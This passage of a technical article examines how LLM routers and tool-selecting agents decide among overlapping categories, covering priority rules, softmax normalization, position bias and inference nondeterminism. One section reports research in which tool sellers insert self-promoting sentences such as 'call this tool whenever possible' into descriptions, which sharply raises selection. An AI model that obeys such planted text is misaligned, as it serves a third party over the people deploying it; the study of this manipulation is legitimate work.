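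Creel and Hellman take a different view when many employers or lenders use the same rule. If one hiring manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, everyone else can apply elsewhere. If a widely used algorithm has learned an equally pointless pattern, it rejects the same people everywhere it is used. They argue that exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. They suggest breaking up the repetition, for example by choosing at random among equally accurate models for each decision.

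Routers can repeat an arbitrary rule too, especially if many companies use the same ready-made descriptions. In the example with 1,000 requests, suppose the 200 people in the overlap send the same requests every week for ten weeks. A router that always chooses A misroutes the same 60 people's requests every week. If the router flips a coin instead, each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being misrouted all ten times. But errors rise from 60 a week to about 100, and about 70 of those affect people whose requests belonged in A.

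Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what people lose. Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that the harm of repeated exclusion depends on its context and scale, and they single out employment, education and credit as foundational goods. Jain, Creel and Wilson favor randomization in some settings in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), but warn that it would be unjust in others, such as criminal justice. For questions about contracts, 40 extra errors a week seem a lot to accept just to spread the errors around.

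Barocas and colleagues object to Creel and Hellman's tolerance of isolated arbitrary decisions. They argue that people would not accept a lender that flipped a coin, even if other lenders were available, because deciding by coin flip shows a lack of respect for the applicants. Governments often have a legal duty to give rational grounds, since people can't take their case to a different government. By that standard, the order in which categories are listed isn't a good enough reason for a benefits agency's router to choose one over another, though it may be for a chat site's.

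Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, challenge the argument about scale instead. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90 different ones. Using more algorithms changes only who misses out. This reply is weaker for routing, because places at a destination usually aren't scarce. Sending one person's contract to the wrong model doesn't free up the right model for someone else. The reply would apply to a human review team that can take only 50 cases a day.

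They also argue that a single shared algorithm can make discrimination and other faults easier to find, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking. This point applies better to routing. An author who keeps finding leases in the wrong category can trace the problem to a first-match rule, whereas coin flips leave no such pattern.

### Equally accurate routers that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still give different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. In the example above, two routers that flip separate coins are each right about 90% of the time, but they disagree on about 100 of the 1,000 requests. Where those 100 go depends on which router the company happened to install.

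Changing the prompt can have the same effect. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term prompt multiplicity for prompts that give a model similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Someone who tests two versions of a category description and gets the same accuracy may wrongly conclude that the versions are interchangeable.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports that adding model capacity can reduce the disagreement when it also improves accuracy. Within an overlap like the one above, however, added capacity cannot make a model more accurate than one that always chooses the more common category.

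The amount of disagreement also varies by task. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate models to predict whether people leaving Catalan prisons would return. Two randomly selected models agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements were about people close to the line between the two predictions.

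Singh and Castillo then compared ways of settling these cases. Giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the models achieved higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and for those who didn't) than selecting a model at random or combining the models. Unlike random selection, this rule rests on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. It also benefited from most people not reoffending, much as always choosing A benefits from A being more common. However, it missed more people who did reoffend.

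An arbitrary prediction may also have little effect if a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, selected at random for each application. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but on average, seeing the more favorable score did not meaningfully affect whether the officers admitted someone. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters. With Arch-Router, no person reviews the category, so whatever settles the double match also determines which model answers.

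## Routers that score each category separately

When a request matches two categories, Arch-Router uses a language model to choose between them, and the reason for the choice can't be read from the model. Some other routers use a readable rule: they score each category separately, count it as matched if its score reaches a threshold, and choose among the matches by a priority number that the policy author assigned. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router works this way, and Liu and colleagues, who belong to the project, have analyzed how categories in such a router conflict.

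### Thresholds and priority

In the running example, a question about quantum tunneling scored 0.52 for math and 0.89 for science. Both scores are above the 0.5 threshold, so both categories match. Math has priority 200 and science has priority 100, and each category has its own model. The router checks the categories from the highest priority down and takes the first match, so it sends the question to the math model.

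Science's large lead has no effect, because the router reduces each score to a yes or no before it applies priority. Even if science scored 1.00, the question would still go to math. It would go to science only if the math score fell below the threshold, to 0.49 for example.

An author might have ranked math first so that anything with mathematical content goes to the math model. But an author who thought the two categories didn't overlap had no reason to rank them, so the router's choice between them is arbitrary.

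The router can also compare scores. *vLLM Semantic Router*, the project's white paper (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes priority as the default, chosen because it is predictable, and confidence as the alternative. If two matching categories have equal priority, the router picks the one added first. Under the confidence strategy, it averages the scores of the conditions that each category satisfied and picks the category with the highest average, so the tunneling question would go to science.

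Scoring each category separately seems better, but it works only if the scores are comparable. An exact keyword match always has a confidence of 1.0, whereas the confidence of an embedding match is its cosine similarity. A statistics category triggered by the word "probability" would therefore beat science by 1.0 to 0.89 on a physics question containing that word.

A router can also use thresholds to detect doubt, but a threshold on the top score may catch only weak matches and miss requests that match two categories strongly. The gateway described in NetFoundry's *Semantic routing* compares a request with example prompts for each category. In the sample configuration, the gateway treats a top score of at least 0.75 as confident and returns that category immediately. It treats a top score between 0.5 and 0.75 as ambiguous and asks a language model to decide. A request that scores 0.90 for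 one category and 0.89 for another is therefore "confident", while one that scores 0.60 and 0.10 is "ambiguous".

### From firewall anomalies to six kinds of conflict

Network engineers met the same problem with firewalls. Each firewall rule has a condition, such as a range of addresses, and an action, which is to accept or block the traffic. The first matching rule decides. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, define five anomalies within a single firewall:

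- Shadowing: an earlier rule with a different action matches everything a later rule matches, so the later rule never applies.
- Generalization: a later rule matches everything an earlier rule matches, and more, but has a different action.
- Correlation: two rules with different actions each match some, but not all, of the other's traffic.
- Redundancy: removing a rule would change nothing.
- Irrelevance: no traffic that could pass through the firewall matches the rule.

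Shadowing and redundancy count as errors, while correlation and generalization count only as warnings. Generalization gets a warning because administrators often put a narrow exception ahead of a general rule on purpose. If "analyze legal documents" contains "review contract clauses", putting the contract category first is generalization and putting it second is shadowing. Liu and colleagues blur this distinction in their summary of the firewall research by describing generalization as a broad rule masking a narrower one, which is shadowing.

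People make these mistakes even when every condition is exact. Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for a given security policy, about 40 rules each for a single firewall. The anomalies amounted to about 8% of the rules for experts, 13% for administrators with intermediate experience and 27% for beginners. Many were redundant rules, which waste processing time but don't change what the firewall lets through.

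Liu and colleagues adapt this work to routers and list six conflicts. The first three in the table arise with exact conditions, such as whether a user belongs to a group, and the other three arise when a model produces the scores.

| Conflict | What happens | Can the author find it before deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | A condition such as "math and not math" can never hold | Yes |
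| Structural shadowing | One condition implies another, so the lower-priority category never applies | Yes |
| Structural redundancy | Two conditions are equivalent, so the lower-priority category never applies | Yes |
| Probable conflict | Two categories both match a non-trivial share of real requests | Partly, if the scores come from embeddings |
| Soft shadowing | The higher-priority category usually wins, even when the other scores far higher | Only by trying out requests |
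| Calibration conflict | Two categories list no subject in common, but a classifier matches both near their boundary | Only by trying out requests |

For exact conditions, a program called a satisfiability solver can search for a combination of facts that makes two conditions true at once. It would quickly find the $40 refund request from a customer of twelve years, which fit both of the shop's rules in the earlier example. The list of six has no entry for that case. The shop's rules are exact and partly overlap, which is called correlation in the firewall scheme. Liu and colleagues left correlation out of their version.

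The six types can overlap too. In the tunneling question, math won even though its score was much lower. This is soft shadowing, and it was caused by a calibration conflict, so the question fits both types.

### When two regions intersect

If the scores come from embeddings, geometry can show whether two categories could ever match the same request. Suppose each category has a center, such as the average of its examples' embeddings. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, they all lie on the surface of a sphere in hundreds of dimensions. The requests whose cosine similarity to a center is at least some threshold t are within an angle of arccos(t) from it, and they form a cap, like the area around the North Pole on a globe.

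Two caps intersect if the angle between their centers is less than the sum of their radii:

angle < arccos(t₁) + arccos(t₂)

With both thresholds at 0.8, each cap has a radius of about 36.9 degrees, so the caps intersect if their centers are less than about 73.7 degrees apart. Two categories can therefore match the same point if their centers have a cosine similarity above 0.28, even though a match requires a similarity of at least 0.8. When both thresholds equal t, the cutoff is 2t² − 1, which is 0.62 at a threshold of 0.9 and about −0.02 at 0.7.

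A cutoff of 0.28 is very low for some embedding models. With sentence embeddings from the BERT family of language models, unrelated texts typically have a similarity of 0.4 to 0.7, according to *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026), so even the caps for "recipes" and "tax advice" would probably intersect. Tacheny explains in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) that each model's scores fall within their own narrow range, so the same threshold can keep most pairs of texts with one model and few with another. Replacing the embedding model can therefore create or remove overlaps without any change to the descriptions.

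In the white paper's version of the rule, a category has several example texts instead of one center, and it matches if the request is similar enough to any of them. Its region is a union of caps, one for each example. Two categories with five examples each have 25 pairs of caps that could intersect, and one intersection is enough for the categories to overlap. Adding an example can only enlarge a category's region.

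The test shows whether the caps share any points, but not whether real requests land there. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that this geometry makes the probability of a double match computable for a given embedding model. That probability also depends on the requests, and the paper itself says that knowledge of the requests is missing for classifiers. The test is most useful when the caps don't intersect, because that rules out a double match, but this may seldom happen with a cutoff as low as 0.28.

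Raising the thresholds shrinks the region each category covers, so fewer requests match more than one category but more match none. For two categories whose centers have a similarity of 0.6, the thresholds would have to be about 0.89 to eliminate the overlap. A request that scored 0.85 for the right category and 0.50 for the other would then match neither.

### Softmax normalization

Liu and colleagues propose making the categories compete instead. The author declares a group of mutually exclusive categories, and the router converts their similarities s₁, …, sₖ into shares that add up to 1, using a standard function called softmax:

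pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₖ/τ))

The temperature τ controls how strongly the function favors the category with the highest similarity. A low temperature gives that category nearly the entire share, while a high one makes the shares almost equal. A category now matches if its share, rather than its original similarity, passes the threshold. Very low temperatures divide the sphere into Voronoi regions, in which every request belongs to the nearest center. The embedding model doesn't need to be retrained.

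For the tunneling question, the paper treats 0.52 for math and 0.89 for science as similarities, adds a third category at 0.31, and sets the temperature to 0.1. Dividing the similarities by 0.1 gives 5.2, 8.9 and 3.1, whose exponentials are about 181, 7,332 and 22. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives shares of about 0.024 for math, 0.973 for science and 0.003 for the third category. The paper prints 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04, which no single temperature could produce from these similarities. The error doesn't affect the example's conclusion, since only science passes 0.5 in both sets of shares.

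An error in the paper's theorem matters more. According to the theorem, at most one of k categories can match if the threshold is above 1/k. The proof extends this to any finite temperature on the grounds that the shares add up to 1, but that doesn't follow when there are three or more categories. For example, similarities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.65 at a temperature of 0.1 give shares of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so two categories pass a threshold of 0.4, which is above 1/3. A threshold of 1/2 does guarantee at most one match, because two shares above 1/2 would add up to more than 1. But it can also leave no match, as it would in this example, so the group needs a default.

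Shares also don't show how closely the request matches any category. Similarities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05 give the second category a share of 0.82, although the request isn't very similar to any of the three.

The released software avoids both problems. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Partitions*, the router first finds the categories that matched, then keeps the one with the highest confidence. If none matched, it uses the default. Softmax rescales the matched categories' scores but preserves their order, so it never changes which category the router keeps. The default still needs to be chosen carefully. In a sample configuration from vLLM's release notes (2026), the group consists of technical support and account management, with technical support as the default, so the router treats a request that matches neither as technical support.

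Normalization ensures that at most one category wins, but not necessarily the one the author intended. Suppose the request "Check the non-compete clause in this NDA" has a similarity of 0.81 to "review contract clauses" and 0.83 to "analyze legal documents". At a temperature of 0.1, the shares are 0.45 and 0.55, so the general category wins, even if the author set up the contract category for this kind of request. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 changes the shares to 0.12 and 0.88. The router now looks much more certain, but the similarities still differ by only 0.02, and few authors would choose one model over another on that basis.

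The tunneling example makes normalization look better than it is because science has such a large lead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when two centers are very close, the boundary between them runs through an area full of real requests. They suggest a warning for such pairs, which the released software can issue. The warning alerts the author that the categories are hard to separate, but someone still has to decide which requests belong in each.

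Some categories shouldn't compete, because more than one can be correct. Liu and colleagues also apply normalization to access control, where a program might infer people's roles from their behavior. Someone who asks about biostatistics could match both "researcher" and "medical professional" and get both sets of permissions. Normalization would prevent that by allowing only one role, but a doctor who does research may be entitled to both.

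### Writing out the overlap as a case

A decision tree handles the overlap by giving it a destination of its own. Liu and colleagues adapt the idea from firewall design. In their example, the router first rejects attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, then works through these cases in order:

1. If the request matches both math and science, send it to a physics model.
2. If it matches only math, send it to the math model.
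3. If it matches only science, send it to the science model.
4. Otherwise, send it to the default model.

Each request follows exactly one path, as it would after normalization, but here the author has decided what happens when a request matches two categories. The tunneling question goes to the physics model, whereas priority sent it to math and normalization sent it to science. Each of the paper's three methods picks a single destination, and only the author can say which is right.

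The tree still relies on the scores. If math had scored 0.49 instead of 0.52, the tunneling question would have gone to the science model. The author also can't combine the tree with normalization of the same two categories, because the tree's case for both matching would never arise. The released router has the same limitation because it reduces competing matches to one before it evaluates the routing rules, as vLLM Semantic Router's *Projections* explains.

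Liu and colleagues write that the tree forces the author to deal with the overlap, but the checks they describe wouldn't. The compiler, which translates the author's configuration into a form the router can run, would reject a tree that had no final "otherwise" or had a branch that no request could reach. An author could delete the first case above and still pass both checks. Every request that matched both categories would then go to math, as it did under priority. To force a decision, the compiler would have to require one for every combination of categories, and ten categories have 1,024 combinations. The paper lists the decision tree as future work.

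### Compiler warnings and test blocks

Liu and colleagues built several checks into the compiler, including one that flags any subject listed under two categories. It would catch "college_physics" listed under both math and science, but it misses the tunneling conflict because those two lists share no subjects. It compares only the subjects' names, so it can't detect that two differently named subjects cover the same questions.

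Another check warns when two categories use the same type of score and neither excludes the other. It suggests changing the condition for science to "science and not math". This removes the warning but doesn't change where any request goes, because math already had priority and science only received requests that didn't match math. The tunneling question still goes to the math model. To send it to science, the author would have to exclude science from the math category instead, and the compiler can't determine that the author wants this.

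The author can also put categories into tiers. The router compares tiers by priority, then compares categories within a tier by confidence, so if math and science shared a tier, the tunneling question would go to science. This lets the author keep a strict order where it matters, such as safety checks before everything else, without ranking subjects that have no natural order.

For conflicts that the compiler can't find, the router's author can write a test block, which lists sample requests and the category each should reach. The paper's example expects the tunneling question to reach science. Liu and colleagues describe these tests inconsistently. In one passage, the validator runs each request through the live router, which would expose the mistake. In their account of the implementation, it would miss the mistake because it checks only that the named categories exist and that the requests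 aren't empty. Even when the tests are run through the router, they cover only the requests included in the block.

The router's June 2026 release notes list conflict detection, exclusive groups, test blocks and tiers as features, so these are more than proposals. But the paper reports no error rates. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often two categories match the same real request, how often priority then picks the wrong one, or how much normalization helps. They suggest monitoring live traffic for double matches as future work.

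The closest figures come from vLLM Semantic Router's bug report (2026) on the project's default subject classifier. The classifier identified the right subject for 78.2% of 14,042 exam questions that weren't in its training data. On a separate set of 994 mostly handwritten queries, it scored 74.5% on academic questions but only 58.0% on questions that could belong to several subjects, such as one about the math behind neural networks. More than one subject may be reasonable for such a question, so some of the choices counted as errors could be defensible. The classifier scored almost as low on casually worded questions, at 60.0%, so overlap between subjects is only one of its problems.

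## Language models that choose from a list of descriptions

Language models such as Arch-Router choose from a list of descriptions without following a readable rule like those in vLLM Semantic Router. To find out what determines the choice, researchers change one detail of the list at a time, such as its order, and check whether the choice changes. Most of these studies have models choose between tools rather than categories. Many tools do the same job, so the request often gives no reason to prefer one.

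### Fit and position

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, analyze these choices with a conditional logit model, a formula that economists use for people's choices between, say, a bus and a train. In general form, each option i has a fit score fᵢ and a position score gᵢ, and the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(fᵢ + gᵢ) / (exp(f₁ + g₁) + … + exp(fₖ + gₖ))

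This is the softmax function again, with a temperature of 1. Only differences between the options matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + g)))

Here d is how much better A fits, and g is the position term, which is positive if A comes first and negative if A comes second. If g is plus or minus 1, the probabilities are as follows.

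| A's advantage in fit | Chance of A when A is first | Chance of A when A is second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 29% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98.2% |

Moving A from second place to first multiplies its odds by about 7.4 in every row. This matters a lot when the odds are nearly even, but very little when they are already 55 to 1 in A's favor, as in the last row. Any other feature unrelated to the request also matters mainly when the odds are nearly even.

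In a double match, both descriptions may fit the request perfectly. Their fit scores are then equally high and don't favor either option. Their position scores still differ because the options are at different places in the list.

The formula summarizes a model's choices and doesn't describe how the model makes them. The fit score is inferred from those choices, so it may differ from how well the option suits the request.

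### The order of the list

Researchers first studied order effects in multiple-choice tests. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) and Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that reordering the answers could change which one a language model picked. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effect by moving the correct answer through every position. The problem has persisted through several generations of models, and *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) is among the recent attempts to fix it.

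In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools with identical descriptions and inputs. GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, correctly used the first in 76.7% and never the second. In the formula, GPT-4.1's result gives a position term of roughly 1.8.

Position matters less as options become easier to tell apart. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured how much more often the small model GPT-5.4-nano picked the first of two tools than the second. The gap was 72 percentage points when the listings were identical and 47 when they were equivalent but not identical. When one tool didn't cover the region or language in the request, the gap was zero. The formula predicts this pattern, but the slightly larger GPT-5.4-mini relied on position just as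 much with equivalent listings as with identical ones.

A policy author can't assume that a model will favor the first option in a list, because even a single model's preference can vary between experiments. In an exploratory experiment by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. But when Li and colleagues offered the same model two tools for placing an order, it always picked the first unless the tools' inputs differed.

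Longer lists seem to make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 options and found that models' answers shifted toward the top as the lists grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Numbering the options in reverse did not remove the trend, so it came from the options' order rather than a bias toward low numbers.

### Changing one field at a time

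Li and colleagues studied what besides order affects a model's choice among tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting applications to tools from independent developers. For each tool, the model receives the name of the server that provides it, the tool's own name, a description, and a list of parameters, which are the inputs the tool accepts. Parameters can differ widely even among tools for the same job. The researchers counted 78 different sets of parameters among 169 tools named "send_email".

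The researchers tested five models on five tasks, such as sending an email or getting the weather, with 50 requests for each task. In each comparison, the tools differed in only one of the four fields, and the researchers rotated the order so that each tool appeared equally often in each position.

Tool names made little difference. In one task, the models chose among three tools for creating an issue, such as a bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub. When only the tool names differed, four of the five models picked the first tool in 79% to 96% of trials, against 33% expected by chance. With two tools for placing an order, all five picked the first in 92% to 100% of trials.

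The layout of the parameters had a much larger effect. In the GitHub task, one version had separate fields for the owner, repository, title and text of the issue, while the other had a single field that accepted anything. All five models picked a version with separate fields in at least 93% of trials. But the single-field version didn't state which inputs it needed, which is a good reason to avoid it.

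The order task is a fairer test of layout, because both versions named the same three inputs and differed only in whether they were grouped inside an outer field. With two tools to choose from, GPT-5.4 mini picked the ungrouped version 97% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 76% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 44%. Qwen3.7-Plus picked whichever came first. Layout can affect the choice between equivalent tools, but the effect varies by model.

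The way a set of tools is written can also affect whether a model completes its task. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, rewrote sets of tools in up to 32 equivalent ways and tested eleven models on them. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on the version.

Changing one parameter name sometimes changed which tool a model chose. Li and colleagues offered models two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. When one tool called the field "to" and the other called it "recipient_id", the models picked the second tool only 1–10% of the time, but this rose to 35–51% when the second tool used "receiver" instead. None of the requests contained the word "receiver", so the models weren't simply matching words. "Recipient_id" suggests an account number, whereas the requests gave email addresses. The preference largely disappeared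 when the researchers added the same explanation to both fields.

The wording of the request also affected which tool the models chose. Some tools took a repository's owner and name as separate fields, and others took both as a single path. Every model's preference for separate fields weakened when the request gave a single path, and for Qwen3.7-Plus it reversed. This seems sensible, since the model can copy the path straight into the field. Some of the differences Li and colleagues tested are modest reasons to prefer one tool, although they describe the tools as functionally similar.

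### Fit as the model judges it

All five models chose correctly when only one tool could do what the request explicitly asked. Li and colleagues gave one of two email tools an optional field for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models picked the tool listed first in 81% to 100% of trials. When the request did mention one, they picked the tool with the extra field every time, even if it was listed second.

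But that result depended on a clear parameter name. When the tool with the extra field also used "recipient_id", GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro picked it in only 53% to 67% of trials, even though the request asked for a copy. In the other trials, they picked the tool that couldn't send one. The misleading name made the right tool look unsuitable.

Wang found a similar problem with numbers. GPT-5.4-nano had to choose between a tool with a 5 MB limit and one with a 2 GB limit for a 300 MB file. It picked the 5 MB tool half the time. Adding praise to that tool's description raised the figure to 80%. Neither of the two models in this test made such mistakes when the limit was a region or language, with or without praise.

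Irrelevant features can also decide cases where one category is clearly right, if the model fails to recognize it. Suppose a company sends contracts worth more than $50,000 to one category and smaller contracts to another. The descriptions don't overlap, but if a request gives only a monthly fee and the length of the contract, the model has to multiply them to find the right category. If it doesn't, both descriptions may seem to fit equally well, and their order may determine which one the model chooses.

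### Descriptions that promote themselves

Faghih and colleagues mainly studied what happens when someone edits a description to attract more requests. They offered models a tool alongside a copy with an edited description, in both orders. In one edit, they added a claim that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. Both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used this edited tool more than seven times as often as the original. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than eleven.

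Subtler claims worked on only some models. Saying that a tool was actively maintained made GPT-4.1 use it about four times as often as the original, but Qwen2.5-7B less than twice as often. Rewriting the description in a professional or casual tone had little effect on either model. Across ten models, the edited tool with the assertive sentence had a correct usage rate of 81.8%, compared with 7.3% for the original.

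Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can't fully solve the problem, because nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They suggest giving models trustworthy records of each tool's past performance. This would help in a public marketplace, where providers write their own descriptions and earn money when a model picks their tools. In an ordinary router, one policy author writes all the descriptions and has no competitors.

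Whether the router should follow a sentence in a description also depends on who wrote it. If a policy author adds "use this category whenever possible", the router should arguably follow it, since it is in effect a precedence rule. If a tool's seller writes the same sentence, following it would put the seller's interests ahead of the policy author's. A company where each team describes its own agent falls somewhere in between. A team that finds its agent underused may add a confident sentence to the description and unintentionally take requests away from other teams.

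### Measuring the bias

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences among real tools. They sorted tools from an online marketplace into ten groups of five interchangeable ones, such as five weather services. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

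To measure how far a model's choices were from an even split, they used the total variation distance:

δ = ½ (|P₁ − 1/K| + … + |Pₖ − 1/K|)

K is the number of tools, and P₁ to Pₖ are the shares of requests they received. If one of five tools gets 60% of the requests and the others get 10% each, δ is 0.4, meaning 40% of the choices would have to change to make the split even. With five tools, δ can reach at most 0.8, which happens when one tool gets every request. The researchers calculated δ once for the tools and once for the positions on the list, then averaged the two.

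| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The average understates the bias. A model that always took the first tool would score 0.8 for position and 0 for tools, because each tool comes first equally often. Its average would be 0.4, and two of the seven models come close to that. The separate figures are easier to interpret. For example, DeepSeek's position bias of 0.504 is equivalent to picking the same place on the list about 70% of the time and splitting the rest evenly among the other places.

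Blankenstein and colleagues also noticed that position bias tended to be higher in groups without a clear favorite tool than in groups with one. This agrees with the conditional logit model, but the measure itself produces some of the pattern. If a model always picks the same tool, the position it picks changes with each rotation, so its position bias has to be zero.

Descriptions influenced the choice more than names did. When the researchers replaced the descriptions and parameter explanations with random text, Gemini's choices shifted by 0.45 on the same scale. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted its choices by 0.34. The swap reversed the two tools' popularity in some groups but changed very little in others.

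The paper offers fairly weak evidence for its abstract's claim that similarity between the request and the description is the strongest driver of selection. The correlation between how closely a tool's function description matched the requests and how often the model picked it was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini. For GPT-4.1 mini it was 0.11, which could easily be chance with only 50 tools. Together, the seven features that the researchers examined, including the length and age of the tool's entry, explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices.

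Training may explain some of the rest. When researchers gave a small Qwen model extra training on text full of references to one language-detection tool, that tool's share of requests rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, even though the list of tools was the same. A policy author has no practical way to check for this kind of familiarity. Most of the models also tended to favor the same tools, so switching models might not remove a preference.

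### Filtering, then sampling evenly

Blankenstein and colleagues propose splitting the choice into two steps. A smaller language model first lists every tool that could handle the request, and ordinary software then picks one at random, with equal chances. With GPT-4.1 mini, this lowered the average bias from 0.380 to 0.094, and the position bias alone from 0.422 to 0.079.

The researchers tested the first step separately on 1,000 requests, each with eight tools to choose from, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools that the filter returned, 99.6% were suitable, but it found only 88.6% of the suitable ones. When exactly two tools were suitable, the filter returned both only 54% of the time. The reported figures imply that it returned just one in the other 46% of cases, so nearly half of these double matches would have looked like single matches. If the filter tends to omit the same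 tool, or the tool in the same position, some of the original bias will remain.

The random pick in the second step suits a marketplace, where an even split is fair to the sellers. It suits a policy author only if the author has no preference among the matching categories. Otherwise, always choosing the more common category is more accurate than picking at random, as in the earlier example with 1,000 requests. An author could still use the filter and replace the random pick with their own rule.

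Shuffling the list for each request is a simpler way to even out position effects, and Wang recommends it for tool registries. The drawback for a router with fixed destinations is that the same request could go to different models on different days. A category that used to be chosen because it came first would now be chosen only some of the time.

### From equivalent tools to overlapping categories

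All of these studies rely heavily on equivalent or nearly equivalent tools, which are a limiting case of overlap. Two weather services, for example, can handle all the same requests. The two categories in the contract example differ in wording and breadth, so their fit scores for the same request are unlikely to be equal. If a language model has even a moderate preference for the narrower category, the conditional logit model predicts a much smaller position effect than it does for identical tools.

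How much smaller is hard to estimate. When Li and colleagues varied all four fields of two email tools at once, position still had a strength of 0.71 to 2.46 in the four models with precise estimates. A preference for the narrower category would have to be stronger than that for a model to choose that category more than half the time when it is in an unfavorable position. None of these studies tested Arch-Router, whose training on lists of categories may have made it more or less sensitive to order than a general model.

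The conditional logit model may also be too simple for longer lists. It assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on the other options. In the email task with three tools, however, Gemini 3.5 Flash strongly favored a fuller description when only one tool had it, but favored the brief description when two tools had the fuller one. If routers behave similarly, adding a third legal category could change how they choose between the first two.

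### Different answers on different runs

The same request can also go to different categories even when the list hasn't changed. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the temperature setting is above zero, the software picks the next token partly at random. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time, but in practice the answer sometimes varies.

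*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this to rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still gives 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

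The order of additions changes because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the chip divides up long sums. Other people's traffic can therefore affect which category a request goes to, although none of their text reaches the router. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave identical results.

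Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. With the change, a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

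Such tiny errors can change the output only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that they reversed the order of the top two tokens when the probabilities were this close, mostly when numbers were stored with few digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also attributes these reversals to small differences between processing a request with others and processing it alone. Fu (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed.

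A router that returns only a category name generates just a few tokens, so its output has few chances to differ between runs. A model that writes out its reasoning first has many more. Rounding differences change the choice only when two categories are almost exactly tied, whereas list order can change it when they are further apart. A router that gives the same answer on every run may therefore still be influenced by the order of the list.

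A hosted model can also change without notice. Blankenstein and colleagues saw unusually large differences between DeepSeek's runs in some groups of tools, and found that the provider had updated the model partway through the experiment. A router that relies on a hosted model could therefore start choosing differently when two descriptions match the same request, even if the descriptions and their order stay the same.

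## How many errors overlapping descriptions cause

Tran and colleagues warn about overlapping descriptions, but they give only the contract example as support and don't measure the effect. Their main result, an overall score of 93.17% for Arch-Router, comes from tests that probably contained little harmful overlap.

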